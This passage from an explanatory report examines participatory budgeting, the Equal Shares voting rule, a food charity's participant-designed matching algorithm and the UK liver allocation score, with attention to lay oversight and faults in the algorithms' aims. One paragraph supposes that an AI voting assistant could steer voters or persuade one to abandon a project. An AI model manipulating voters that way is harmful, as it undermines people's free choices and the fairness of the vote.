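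The adopters were already richer, more urban and better educated than other places, which could distort the comparison. When Gonçalves matched them with non-adopters of similar income or schooling, the gain in health and sanitation fell to two points and the drop in deaths to about one per 1,000. A comparison among only the 228 adopters, which started at different times, showed a gain of 1.2 points and again a drop of about one death per 1,000. In both tests the result for deaths is significant only at the 10 percent level, so chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in ten. The spending result is firmer, but Brazilian municipal accounts usually count street paving as health and sanitation, so some of the extra money may have gone to paving.

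In *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, Touchton and Wampler (2014) used data from 1989 to 2008 to study the 253 Brazilian cities with at least 100,000 residents. Cities with participatory budgeting spent more on health care and sanitation, had more civic groups and had lower infant mortality. These associations grew stronger the longer a programme lasted. In a summary for Good Authority, Touchton and Wampler reported that infant mortality was almost 20 percent lower in cities that had used participatory budgeting for more than eight years. An earlier study by Boulding and Wampler, with data from 1991 to 2000, found only small reductions in extreme poverty.

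Programmes may need time to work, which would reconcile the two results. But the cities that kept a programme for eight years were not a random sample. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?*, which uses data from all Brazilian municipalities between 1996 and 2016, finds that programmes lasted longer where the budget per person and investment were higher and the same political forces stayed in office. Those conditions might reduce infant deaths even without assemblies. Touchton and Wampler control for several such factors, but no list of controls can rule out all of them.

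Comparing only municipalities that adopted participatory budgeting avoids part of this difficulty. *Designing Institutions to Improve Well-Being* covers 114 that had programmes between 2009 and 2016. Infant mortality was lower where the programme had more participants, gave them more to deliberate about and connected them to the bodies that made policy all year round.

### Decline and capture

The number of Brazilian programmes peaked at 137 in 2004 and then fell. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* attributes the decline more to money than to ideology, since parties on both the left and the right abandoned the system. Federal rules required cities to spend fixed amounts on health and education, and a fiscal law of 2000 limited how much they could borrow. Local investment, the part of the budget that residents could decide, shrank. Mayors then failed to deliver what the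 assemblies had chosen, and both mayors and residents lost interest.

In Porto Alegre the assemblies decided about 15 percent of the city's budget in the early 1990s and mostly 8 or 9 percent in the second half of the decade. After the Workers' Party lost the 2004 city election, its successors kept the meetings and attendance held up, but between 2005 and 2016 the city completed only 42 percent of the projects in its plans. Data on the progress of works, which the city had begun to put online, became hard to get. In 2017 a new mayor suspended the process for two years. Residents had a large say in the list of projects, but they had no power to prevent the suspension because participatory budgeting had always been a mayor's initiative, with no standing in the constitution.

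Complaints of capture were much older. The city's executive chaired the council's process, set the agenda and had its departments speak first. Wagle and Shah report that councillors complained that they had too little time to consult their neighbours and that officials withheld information on the pretext that it was too technical. Some critics said the council merely endorsed plans the executive had already made, which would be formal co-optation in Selznick's sense. But Abers and colleagues found that when the council demanded more information or challenged a proposal, the government respected its authority.

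The evidence on party capture is weaker. People at the assemblies identified with the Workers' Party more than the average resident did, and the party's vote in the city rose from 34 percent in 1988 to over 56 percent in 1996, but the party might have earned those votes by building sewers. The later period looks worse. The city dropped term limits for councillors, and one scholar told Abers and colleagues that "community oligarchies" allied with politicians had captured the process. Only one interviewee said this, but several others also reported that private favours were increasing.

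### How Equal Shares counts votes

Many newer programmes skip the councils and let residents vote directly on a list of projects. Most cities then fund projects in order of votes received until the money runs out. Researchers call this the greedy rule. It is simple, but a group slightly larger than the others can win everything.

The Method of Equal Shares is an algorithm that divides the budget equally among voters before counting any votes. It funds a project only if the project's supporters can pay for it from their shares. At each step, it picks the affordable project that costs its supporters the least per unit of benefit.

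Take a budget of 100 and ten voters, who get 10 each. There are three projects.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | six voters | 10 |
| B | 40 | the other four voters | 10 |
| C | 40 | the same six as A | 6.67 |

The greedy rule funds A and C, which have six votes each and use up the whole 100. The four voters who wanted B get nothing, although they are 40 percent of the voters and B costs 40 percent of the budget.

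Under Equal Shares, with each funded project counted as one unit of benefit for everyone who supports it, C is funded first because it costs the least per supporter. Its six supporters pay 6.67 each and have 3.33 left, or 20 between them, which is far too little for A. The other four voters still have 10 each and spend it all on B. The rule therefore funds C and B, with 20 left over.

The six voters could fairly object that A lost despite having more votes than B, and that a fifth of the money is unspent. Total benefit also falls, from 12 units under the greedy rule, where six people get two projects each, to 10 units under Equal Shares, where ten people get one each. The case for Equal Shares is that every voter gets a project.

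The outcome also depends on how the rule measures benefit. Suppose a project's benefit to each supporter equals its cost, so that A gives each supporter 60 units and C gives 40. A supporter then pays 10 for 60 units of A or 6.67 for 40 units of C. The price per unit is the same, so A and C tie. If the tie goes to A, its supporters spend everything they have, the other four buy B, and the city uses its whole budget. Choosing between these two measures is part of setting the aim, and the people who run the vote have to do it before anyone votes, along with setting the rules for ties and leftover money.

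### The votes in Wieliczka and Aarau

Wieliczka, a town in southern Poland, was the first to use Equal Shares, in April 2023, for a budget of one million zloty. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* compares the result with what the usual rule would have produced. Equal Shares greatly reduced the share of voters with no influence on the outcome and selected projects from the southern part of the municipality that would otherwise have missed out. AGH University's *How to please voters* adds that more voters were satisfied with the result than under the older method. The university helped develop Equal Shares, so it is assessing its own work, but outsiders can check its assessment against the ballots.

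Aarau in Switzerland followed in June 2023 with a budget of 50,000 francs and 33 proposed projects. Each voter spread ten points over at least three projects to show how strongly they felt about each. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports 1,703 voters out of 14,310 eligible, about 12 percent, including immigrants and teenagers. An equal share of the budget came to about 29 francs per voter. According to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), the method funded 17 projects, with some money going to every district. The greedy rule would have funded seven projects, most of them more expensive. According to *Election Results*, the Polish town of Świecie used the method in September 2023 for a budget of 1.07 million zloty.

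The figure of seven is based on the assumption that people would have voted the same way and proposed the same projects under the greedy rule, which may not be true. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, the city had told proposers in advance that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. This gave them a reason to keep costs down.

The wider spread leaves some popular projects unfunded. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) finds that Equal Shares is likely to drop some of the four most popular projects that the greedy rule would have funded. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) reran 35 of that city's budget votes from 2019 to 2022. Equal Shares raised satisfaction for the minority who had done worst and lowered it for the majority who had done best. Average satisfaction fell, as it did for the ten voters above.

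### Did voters understand it?

Equal Shares is harder to explain and understand than the greedy rule, according to the Amsterdam study. Aarau tried to make up for this by describing on its website how the method works before the vote, and showing there afterwards how the money had been divided among the districts. Both ideas came from a laboratory experiment reported in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*. Participants voted on an imaginary city budget and judged Equal Shares fairer than the greedy rule.

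*Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) likewise reports that citizens preferred proportional methods, which had strong legitimacy even without very technical explanations. This helps a city that wants people to accept the result, but it is less helpful for oversight, because voters who trust a rule they have not followed step by step would probably also trust a badly chosen one if the city's website made it sound fair.

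Still, not every voter has to follow the steps. The supporters of a losing project have a reason to check the count, and only one of them needs to be able to use a spreadsheet or know somebody who can.

### Why anyone can repeat the count

A count under Equal Shares needs only the budget, the cost of each project, the ballots and the published rule, and the same inputs always give the same winners. A resident who has these inputs can repeat the count without the city's permission or software, and without relying on an official's account of the steps. If the resident's winners differ from those the city announced, either somebody made a mistake or the city used a different rule.

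Many of the inputs are already public. *Participatory Budgeting* (2023) introduced Pabulib, an open library of ballots from real budget votes, along with free tools for analysing them. The paper also recounted past elections under other rules and found that Equal Shares would have given considerably fairer results than the greedy rule. Published ballots therefore let outsiders check the count and see what a different aim would have changed. Before choosing a rule, a lay board could ask to see last year's ballots counted under two rules.

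Residents cannot check a system like the Californian housing tool this way. A learned model gets its weights from training, whether on old case files or, as at one food charity, on participants' own choices. To repeat its rankings, a resident would need those weights and every applicant's personal records, including hospital visits and jail stays. The county cannot publish those records. An auditor with confidential access could rerun the whole ranking, but residents would then have to trust the auditor.

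Even a perfect rerun of a housing model would prove less than a recount of a budget vote. In a budget vote, the ballots are the preferences that the rule is meant to serve, so a correct count settles whether the rule was followed. A housing model makes a forecast, and repeating its calculation shows that the computer did what its designers built it to do, but not whether the forecast was good.

In budget votes too, a recount can't detect false ballots or a wrong cost estimate, because it takes both as given. In the example with ten voters, suppose an official puts the cost of B at 41 instead of 40. B's four supporters have only 40 between them, so B fails. After funding C, the city has 60 left. If its rule is to spend leftover money on the most popular remaining project, it funds A, and the result is A and C, just as under the greedy rule. Every resident who recounts will get the same result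 as the city. To catch the error, somebody has to question the estimate for B, and the residents of Providence could not question an estimate like this when the official talked about the cost of playgrounds per square foot.

### AI on both sides of the ballot

Cities and civic groups now use AI at other stages of participation, which a recount cannot check. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a study, conducted with the OECD, of 50 cases in 22 countries. The cases cover citizen participation in general, not only budgeting. The most common uses are software that sorts and condenses many comments, chatbots that answer residents' questions, and automatic translation.

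All three could help a budget vote. A translated ballot guide reaches people who would otherwise stay at home, and a city with 900 proposals cannot easily put them all on a ballot. But if the sorting software folds a request for a wheelchair ramp into an item called "park improvements", the ramp never reaches the ballot, and nobody can tell from the ballots that it was proposed. The city could publish every original proposal next to the item that absorbed it. Each proposer would then have only one entry to check, and would know better than anyone whether it was right.

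AI may also help people fill in their ballots, or vote on their behalf. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* argues that proportional rules offer some protection against the risks of this. In the ten-voter example, an AI assistant that steered the six supporters of A and C could not stop the other four from funding B under Equal Shares, because those four can pay for it alone. But if the assistant persuaded one of the four not to support B, the remaining three would have only 30 between them and B would fail.

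A Swiss experiment from 2025 gave residents more of the design work. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes how 38 residents on the Kultur Komitee judged 121 proposals and distributed 378,901 francs among 43 of them. The residents named eight kinds of impact they wanted the money to have and voted on how much weight each should have. They then discussed the proposals in groups, one for each kind of impact, before assigning their own points. The algorithm gave every resident an equal budget and every group a budget in proportion to its weight. Anyone repeating the count would need the groups' evaluations and weights as well as the individual votes.

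## A food charity's matching algorithm built by the people it affects

Residents can vote once a year on a list of parks and playgrounds, but food donations come too often for a vote on each one. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. Its dispatchers decide which pantry, shelter or other non-profit gets each load, and volunteers drive it there. In the late 2010s a dispatcher might place more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often chose whoever was convenient or came to mind, and a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations.

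Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the people who give, carry, receive and allocate a charity's food to design a rule for distributing it. The researchers fitted a small model to each person's judgments so that a computer could predict how that person would rank the possible recipients of any new donation. The computer then combined the predicted rankings into one list. Researchers call this approach virtual democracy.

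### Who took part

The 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one, were three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The charity emailed its contact list, and the researchers answered replies in the order they came, while trying to get a mix of organisations. They paid participants $10 an hour. Over a year, 15 completed all the individual sessions, and the other eight dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed.

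The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients rarely know how the food reached their pantry and that the charity had no contact details for them, so pantry staff spoke on their behalf. All but one of the participants were white, and of the 16 who answered questions about themselves, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree.

### From choices to a model

The researchers took the factors from an earlier interview study by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, the last of whom worked at the charity. They kept those that people had mentioned most and that had reliable data. Three were the poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food in the neighbourhood of a recipient's clients. The others were the number of clients, travel time from the donor, weeks since the last donation, number of donations in the past three months, and whether the food was a common kind such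 as bread.

The researchers left out the type of organisation because it might lead participants to guess at the clients' race, sex or age. One recipient was an animal shelter, and a participant who thought a children's programme should come before it could not put that preference into the model.

In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about random pairs of imaginary recipients. One pantry might serve 200 people in a very poor area 35 minutes away and have received food last week. The other might serve 50 people in a better-off area ten minutes away and have received nothing for three months. Participants chose one recipient from each pair and explained their thinking aloud.

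The model gives each recipient a score by multiplying each factor, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding up the results. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, it treats each choice as a comparison of two scores with some random noise added. In the version that Ariel Procaccia, one of the researchers, teaches in *Social Choice and AI* (2026), the chance that a person picks recipient *x* over recipient *y* is

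Φ(score of *x* − score of *y*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into 50 percent and a large positive difference into nearly 100 percent.

Suppose a volunteer's weights are 2 for poverty and −1 for travel time. A pantry with a poverty value of 0.8 and a travel value of 0.5 scores 1.1. Another with values of 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.3. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that the volunteer will choose the first pantry about 79 percent of the time. To fit the model, the computer looks for the weights that make the volunteer's actual answers most likely.

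Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the simple weighted sum predicted best and was the easiest to explain. It couldn't represent the preference several participants had for medium-sized organisations, because a single weight on size can only favour larger or smaller ones. A version that allowed for this preference was slightly less accurate overall, probably because each person had answered too few questions to fit the extra weights.

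### Two ways of asking

In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. They then judged 50 new pairs, and the researchers compared their answers with those of the learned models and the handwritten rules. Across the 14 people with results for both, the learned models matched 83 percent of answers on average and the handwritten rules matched 78 percent. The learned models ranged from 56 percent, little better than chance, to 94 percent.

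Participants saw both models as unlabelled graphs and chose the one that represented them better. Ten of 15 picked the learned model. The director of a shelter and pantry picked his own rule, although it matched 76 percent of his answers and the learned model matched 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case choices.

One member of the charity's staff thought about daily operations and favoured short trips when she compared pairs of recipients, but favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote rules. She kept the model learned from her comparisons because it was closer to what mattered in practice. An agency that wanted a particular answer from a lay board might therefore get it by choosing which method the board uses.

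### Adding up the rankings

The researchers combined the rankings with the Borda count, a voting rule that assigns points by position. Suppose a dispatcher, a pantry director and a volunteer each have a model that ranks a youth club, a pantry and a shelter. With three recipients, each participant's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none.

| | Youth club | Pantry | Shelter |
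|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pantry director | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteer | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total with equal votes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the charity's weights | 92 | 89 | 86 |

With equal votes, the shelter comes first. However, all but one participant thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave 46 of 100 votes to the charity's staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. If the three people in the example each cast their whole group's votes and the donors don't vote, the order reverses and the youth club comes first.

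The participants gave the staff nearly half of the votes because the staff ran the operation and knew most about it. Each of the three staff members had about 15 votes, and each recipient organisation had three. The staff's knowledge was a sensible reason to listen to them, but their past decisions had caused the problem.

The rule for combining the rankings also has to tolerate wrong predictions. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that the Borda count does. If one recipient's true average score is well above another's, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also constructed a case in which any rule based on head-to-head majorities would probably rank two recipients in the wrong order, despite large margins between them. The Borda proof assumes that errors are random and independent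 across voters. An outdated poverty figure would skew all 23 models' predictions in the same direction, and adding voters would not correct the error.

### How the results compared with the dispatchers'

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity had handled between March and August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
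|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per recipient | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the clients' area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index runs from 0, when every recipient gets the same number of donations, to 100, when one gets them all. Choosing recipients at random produced an index of 32, so a lottery would have spread the food more evenly than the participants' rule did. The rule's advantage over a lottery was sending more food to poor areas. It also led to shorter drives than the dispatchers' choices did, although the charity had worried that fairer sharing would mean longer ones.

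The comparison is somewhat biased in the algorithm's favor. The simulation excluded recipients that did not take the kind of food on offer or would not be open long enough, but a real dispatcher must also reach a recipient who accepts the food and find a volunteer willing to make the trip. Lee and colleagues also did not test a simple rule, such as sending each load to the nearby pantry that had waited longest, so the gains might have come from using any consistent rule, whoever designed it.

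### What the participants found out

The staff discovered that they had been applying different rules. Some favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones, and they disagreed about how much poverty, income and food access should count. A pantry's chances of receiving food may have depended on who was on shift. The charity had given its dispatchers a broad mission and left each to interpret it, so nobody had needed to write these preferences down.

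Staff had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some gave the recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One staff member wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from volunteers who complained.

None of the participants had a background in programming, and several said they now understood algorithms better and trusted this one. A school dining manager thought it was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, which would be little help in judging an algorithm built by strangers. A volunteer came to trust the charity less because its staff had given little weight to poverty and food access. She still thought the algorithm was fair, but she couldn't tell whether the other participants had put enough effort into their models, and she was glad that a person would make the final decision.

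### What the charity put into use

The participants' models seem never to have been used to allocate real food. Lee and colleagues had connected their tool to the charity's software, where it could show a dispatcher the top 12 recipients and how each group had ranked them, but they described a field trial as their next step. In his 2026 lecture, Procaccia still uses historical data to illustrate the project's performance.

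The charity did adopt a simpler tool. It shares its software, Food Rescue Hero, with about two dozen other food charities, according to Axios' *Pittsburgh food rescue scales up as hunger deepens* (2025). Food Rescue Hero's July 2024 post, *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, reports that dispatchers routed every delivery in 2023 and introduces Suggested Nonprofits, a ranked list that grew out of the organisation's work with Lee. The software removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, and ranks the rest higher if they are close to the donor or have not received food for a while. The post does not mention the participants' models or a vote.

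Distance and time since the last donation are the two factors the charity's own staff weighted most heavily in 2019. The other groups gave about as much weight to poverty, income and food access, and the new list uses none of these. Food Rescue Hero says that data on food insecurity are patchy across the areas its partners serve, and that it hopes to add them later. This is a reasonable difficulty for a large network, but Lee and colleagues used census figures on poverty and income in place of such data.

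Suggested Nonprofits had been widely available for a few months when Food Rescue Hero published *2024*, its review of the year, in January 2025. In a later post, *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, one of the organisation's directors, reports that the quarter of sites with the fewest deliveries have doubled their deliveries since the launch. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without a comparison group, since some sites will have been in the bottom quarter because of a bad few months and would have recovered anyway.

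Researchers have also helped food charities without asking participants to build the rule. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a system that an Indiana charity began using in April 2024 to find food banks for truckloads that shops have rejected. Psomas had also worked on WeBuildAI. The algorithm compares two food banks, the one nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, and picks whichever has received less food per person served. In simulations for Indiana, the food banks received nearly equal shares per person, and drivers travelled on average 12 percent further than on their best route.

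The Indiana rule is much easier to check than 23 sets of weights, since anyone with a map and the running totals could check the rule. But researchers chose its aim. Whether participation makes a system better is still uncertain, and *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) finds limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI.

### Building a rule and watching it run

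WeBuildAI gave its participants a say in the algorithm's aim but no role in overseeing it afterwards. They were not a lay board, because the group included the charity's staff and ended with the study. Nobody had to tell them when the charity built a different tool, and they had no power to stop it. A board with a right to see the list of factors could have noticed, without any statistics, that poverty was missing and asked why the charity could not use census figures.

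It could also have looked for faults in the estimate. Before the launch, Food Rescue Hero found that some recipients' records lacked information such as storage capacity, and it let each partner charity decide whether to suggest those recipients. A charity that said no might exclude a small pantry because nobody had filled in a form. Stanford's formula had a similar gap, since it had no location for its residents. To catch this, a board could ask every few months for a list of recipients that had received nothing and the reason for each.

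Lee and colleagues also suggest using the participants' models to audit an algorithm from each group's point of view. For each load, an auditor could work out how the volunteers or the pantries would have ranked the chosen recipient, and look for a growing gap. But the models record what people thought at one time. One volunteer changed her mind about the importance of an organisation's size during the study, and the final algorithm kept the models of eight people who had left before the end. A board would have to put new questions to new people from time to time. Lee and colleagues had hoped to let participants join or update their models whenever they liked.

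*RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that has helped the charity watch for problems since May 2025 by sorting the comments volunteers leave after each trip. The model flags donors who had no food ready, recipients who were closed and directions that were wrong, and it ranks donors and recipients by how often trips go badly. It was built to improve deliveries and relies on comments about them, so it has no comments about a pantry that dispatchers never call.

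## The British algorithm that offers donor livers

Participants in Pittsburgh designed an algorithm that their food charity seems never to have used. In the United Kingdom, doctors and statisticians designed one to offer donated livers to patients, asked patient groups to comment, and began using it across the country on 20 March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, calls it the National Liver Offering Scheme. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that about 700 people are on the waiting list and that 69 died in one year before they could get a liver.

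Before 2018, each liver went to a transplant centre according to where the donor had died, and the centre's doctors gave it to a patient in great need. The new scheme offers livers to named patients at any of the country's seven centres. It covers only livers from donors who died after a brain injury. These are about half of all donor livers, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. Most of the rest come from donors whose hearts stopped, and doctors at the nearest centre still choose who gets those. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports that the scheme used its main score to offer 68 percent of the livers it covered in the first two years; so the score was used for roughly a third of all offers.

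### How the score works

The official policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), defines the Transplant Benefit Score as the difference between a patient's expected utility from the transplant and the patient's predicted need. Utility means expected survival with the liver on offer. Need means expected survival without a transplant, so a lower figure means a more urgent case. In other words:

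score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021. The organisation's presentation for hospital staff, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, explains each prediction as the area under a survival curve, which shows the share of similar patients who would still be alive at each moment. The area from today to the end of year five is the average time those patients would live within that period. If half of a group died at once and the other half lived through all five years, the area would be 2.5 years.

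To draw the curves, the statisticians used Cox models, a standard tool in medical research. A Cox model starts with a baseline death rate and multiplies it according to the patient's characteristics:

death rate at time *t* = baseline rate at time *t* × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a fact about the patient or the donor, such as the level of sodium in the patient's blood, and each *b* is a weight estimated from past cases. Statisticians usually report the weights as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 for a condition means that having it doubles a patient's predicted death rate. The original weights came from 4,827 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012 and 3,484 who had transplants in those years. Patients with liver cancer had separate models.

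The score in the 2025 policy uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of disease, several blood tests and, for cancer patients, the number and size of tumours. It also uses six facts about the donor, such as age, cause of death and diabetes, so a patient's score changes with every liver.

When a liver becomes available, staff first offer it to patients with special priority, such as those whose livers have suddenly failed. If none of them takes it, the computer picks one of two lists at random, with a nine in ten chance of picking the list of people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. From that list, it ranks by score the patients who have a suitable blood group and weigh within 20 kilograms of the donor. The other list is of people with less common conditions, and the computer ranks them by waiting time. The top patient's centre has 45 minutes to accept. If it declines,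 the offer passes to the next patient, and after seven refusals because of the liver's quality, every centre gets the offer at the same time.

### Who sits on the Liver Advisory Group

The rules come from the Liver Advisory Group, a national committee that advises NHS Blood and Transplant. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, each transplant centre sends two clinicians and has one vote, and a representative for child patients also has one vote. With seven centres, that makes eight votes. The chair, a transplant professional, votes only to break a tie.

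Lay members do not appear among the voters. The group has two of them and two patient partners, who are a recent addition, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Advisory Groups*. According to a report in Manas (2025), *Medical Director Bulletin*, new terms of reference make a quorum depend on the patient partners' attendance. This brings patients into meetings and would let them hold one up by staying away, but it does not give them a vote.

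People outside the transplant profession once had a formal role in approving the rules. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Transplant Policy Review Committee* lists two non-executive board members without clinical transplant experience among those accountable for the committee's decisions. The organisation disbanded the committee in 2020, and an internal group for clinical audit and risk now approves the policy. Patient charities can raise concerns in a separate forum, the Liver Patient Group, which has advisory power at most.

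A national committee has advantages over a city's lay board, such as its own statisticians and a register of every transplant in the country. But liver patients are spread over seven hospitals and rarely know one another. A patient knows only that he or she has not been offered a liver, and has no list of names like the one that let Stanford's residents see who was missing.

### Five years against a lifetime

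The five-year limit has a large effect on young patients. The figures below are invented, but they follow the scheme's arithmetic.

| Invented example | 30-year-old | 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, with this liver | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| **Gain over five years** | **0.9** | **2.4** |
| Years lived in total, with this liver | 38 | 15 |
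| Years lived in total, without a transplant | 6 | 2.5 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **32** | **12.5** |

The scheme would offer the liver to the 62-year-old. If it counted whole lifetimes, it would offer the liver to the 30-year-old, who would gain about two and a half times as many years.

The top row hardly varies because most people survive the operation and the first few years after it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025* gives a five-year survival rate of 83 percent for adults who have a planned transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues calculate in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that nearly every group of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. The score subtracts need from this almost constant number, so it in effect ranks patients by need.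 Yet the designers had preferred it to the older scores because it would also account for how much each patient stood to gain.

A defender of the five-year limit could reply that the table exaggerates the younger patient's loss. Another liver may come in two years, when the 30-year-old will probably still be alive but the 62-year-old may not be. Offering today's liver to the older patient could then save both. But this works only if the younger patient eventually gets a liver, and with a permanent shortage, another 62-year-old will usually be ahead while the younger patient gets sicker. Counting whole lifetimes instead would put young patients first so consistently that many older people would object. No one learns how to choose between these rules in medical training.

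The designers seem to have chosen the five-year limit based on the data they had. Narayanan and colleagues quote them explaining that five years of follow-up was readily available and longer follow-up was not. The limit is part of the target variable, as cost is in the Californian housing tool, so this is a fault in the aim.

Narayanan and colleagues argue that officials and the public pay too much attention to an algorithm's inputs and too little to its target. The scheme's policy, for example, lists all 22 inputs in a table, but its definition of the score does not mention the five-year limit. A lay member who read that definition closely would learn that the donor's diabetes affects the score, but not that any years the patient lives beyond the fifth are not counted.

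### The warning in 2015

In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned the designers through official channels that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group pointed out that younger people lose more years of life when they die, and that a long wait is especially harmful to someone who has yet to start a career or a family. It also noted that children and small adults had priority for small livers, while young adults of ordinary size had to compete with everyone else.

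The group could work this out without survival data, just by knowing where the prediction stopped. This is the best evidence so far that people without technical training can find a fault in an algorithm's objective. They also found it early enough for the designers to fix it easily.

The designers kept the five-year limit in the score when it launched in 2018 and when they made a major revision in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect was. In 2024, Allen and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create the scheme, discussed its limitations and mentioned the five-year limit, but not its effect on young patients. The patient group could comment, but it could not make anyone test its objection or publish an answer.

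### Why cancer patients rarely got offers

The scheme also had a serious fault in its estimate. For about its first three years, people with liver cancer rarely received offers through the score.

A monitoring committee of liver doctors noticed this by counting offers, and the Liver Advisory Group agreed in November 2019 to investigate, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's May 2020 progress report, *National Liver Offering Scheme*. A November 2021 paper with the same title gave the results. Cancer patients made up 21 percent of the waiting list in the scheme's first full year, but when statisticians simulated that year with the original score, a cancer patient ranked first for only 26 of 556 livers, or 5 percent. In proportion to their share of the list, they would have ranked first for about 119. They actually received 66, probably because doctors had turned down some livers on behalf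 of patients ranked above them.

A lay board could have made that count, but could not have told from it alone whether anything was wrong, because people with small tumours might really have been in less danger than the others. Somebody had to examine the predictions to find out. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) made the fault public in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in the medical journal *The Lancet*. The model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it.

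Nobody could have seen this by reading the weights, because cancer patients had their own model with its own baseline. Narayanan and colleagues explain that exposing the problem requires simulated patients. The tester enters the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without, and compares the two predictions.

The methods paper describes a probable cause. Death rates on the waiting list varied from year to year, so the models included the year each patient joined. The data ended in 2012, so the statisticians had to assign later patients to an earlier year. They treated new patients without cancer as if they had joined in 2006, and new cancer patients as if in 2009. For patients without cancer, 2006 was the deadliest year in the data, with an estimated death rate about five times that of 2009. For cancer patients, 2009 was one of the safer years, and the estimated rate in 2011 was about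 2.6 times as high. The choice of years made patients without cancer look more urgent than they were and cancer patients look less urgent. In two simulations that differed only in the assigned years, cancer patients ranked first for 3 percent of livers with the earliest years and 21 percent with the latest.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways. They may well have been healthier, because only 4 percent were in hospital when they joined the list, against 17 percent of the other patients. But they were older, with a median age of 58, against 53 for the others.

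### What the 2022 revision changed

The group that worked on the correction included six doctors, two statisticians and no patients. They compared 14 simulated versions of the scheme. They rejected several in which cancer patients ranked first for less than 10 percent of livers, and two in which cancer patients' share of first places exceeded their share of the list. One of those two had the fewest predicted deaths of the 14 versions, 42, compared with 48 for the version the group recommended.

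A difference of six deaths in a simulation is small and uncertain, and the group also distrusted the survival data behind the version with 42 deaths. Still, its members had to decide how to weigh a fair division of livers between diseases against the number of deaths. A liver recipient with no medical training could have argued that question as well as a surgeon.

The revised score took effect on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. It used data up to 2016 and assigned new patients to the latest period, 2013 to 2016. Few patients had stayed on the list for more than two years without a transplant or other outcome, so the group took its baseline survival curves from published research. It also dropped inputs that made no statistically significant difference. In the simulation, cancer patients' share of livers rose to 15 percent.

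The correction made matters worse for younger patients. People aged 17 to 39 had received 91 livers in the year the statisticians simulated, and under the new version they would have received 78. The number going to people aged 60 and over would have risen from 213 to 252. Under the new version, 38 percent of the younger patients on the list would have received a liver, compared with 64 percent of the older patients. The group saw these results, explained that cancer patients tend to be older, and still recommended the change.

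The revision also introduced an error. The updated model for patients without cancer gave people in hospital a hazard ratio of 0.55, so it predicted they would die on the waiting list at about half the rate of otherwise identical people at home. NHS Blood and Transplant set this effect to zero in May 2023, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. Narayanan and colleagues describe a well-known similar case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care. Anyone who has visited a hospital ward would question a factor like this, even though a statistical test will keep it.

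### Sarah Meredith and the public calculator

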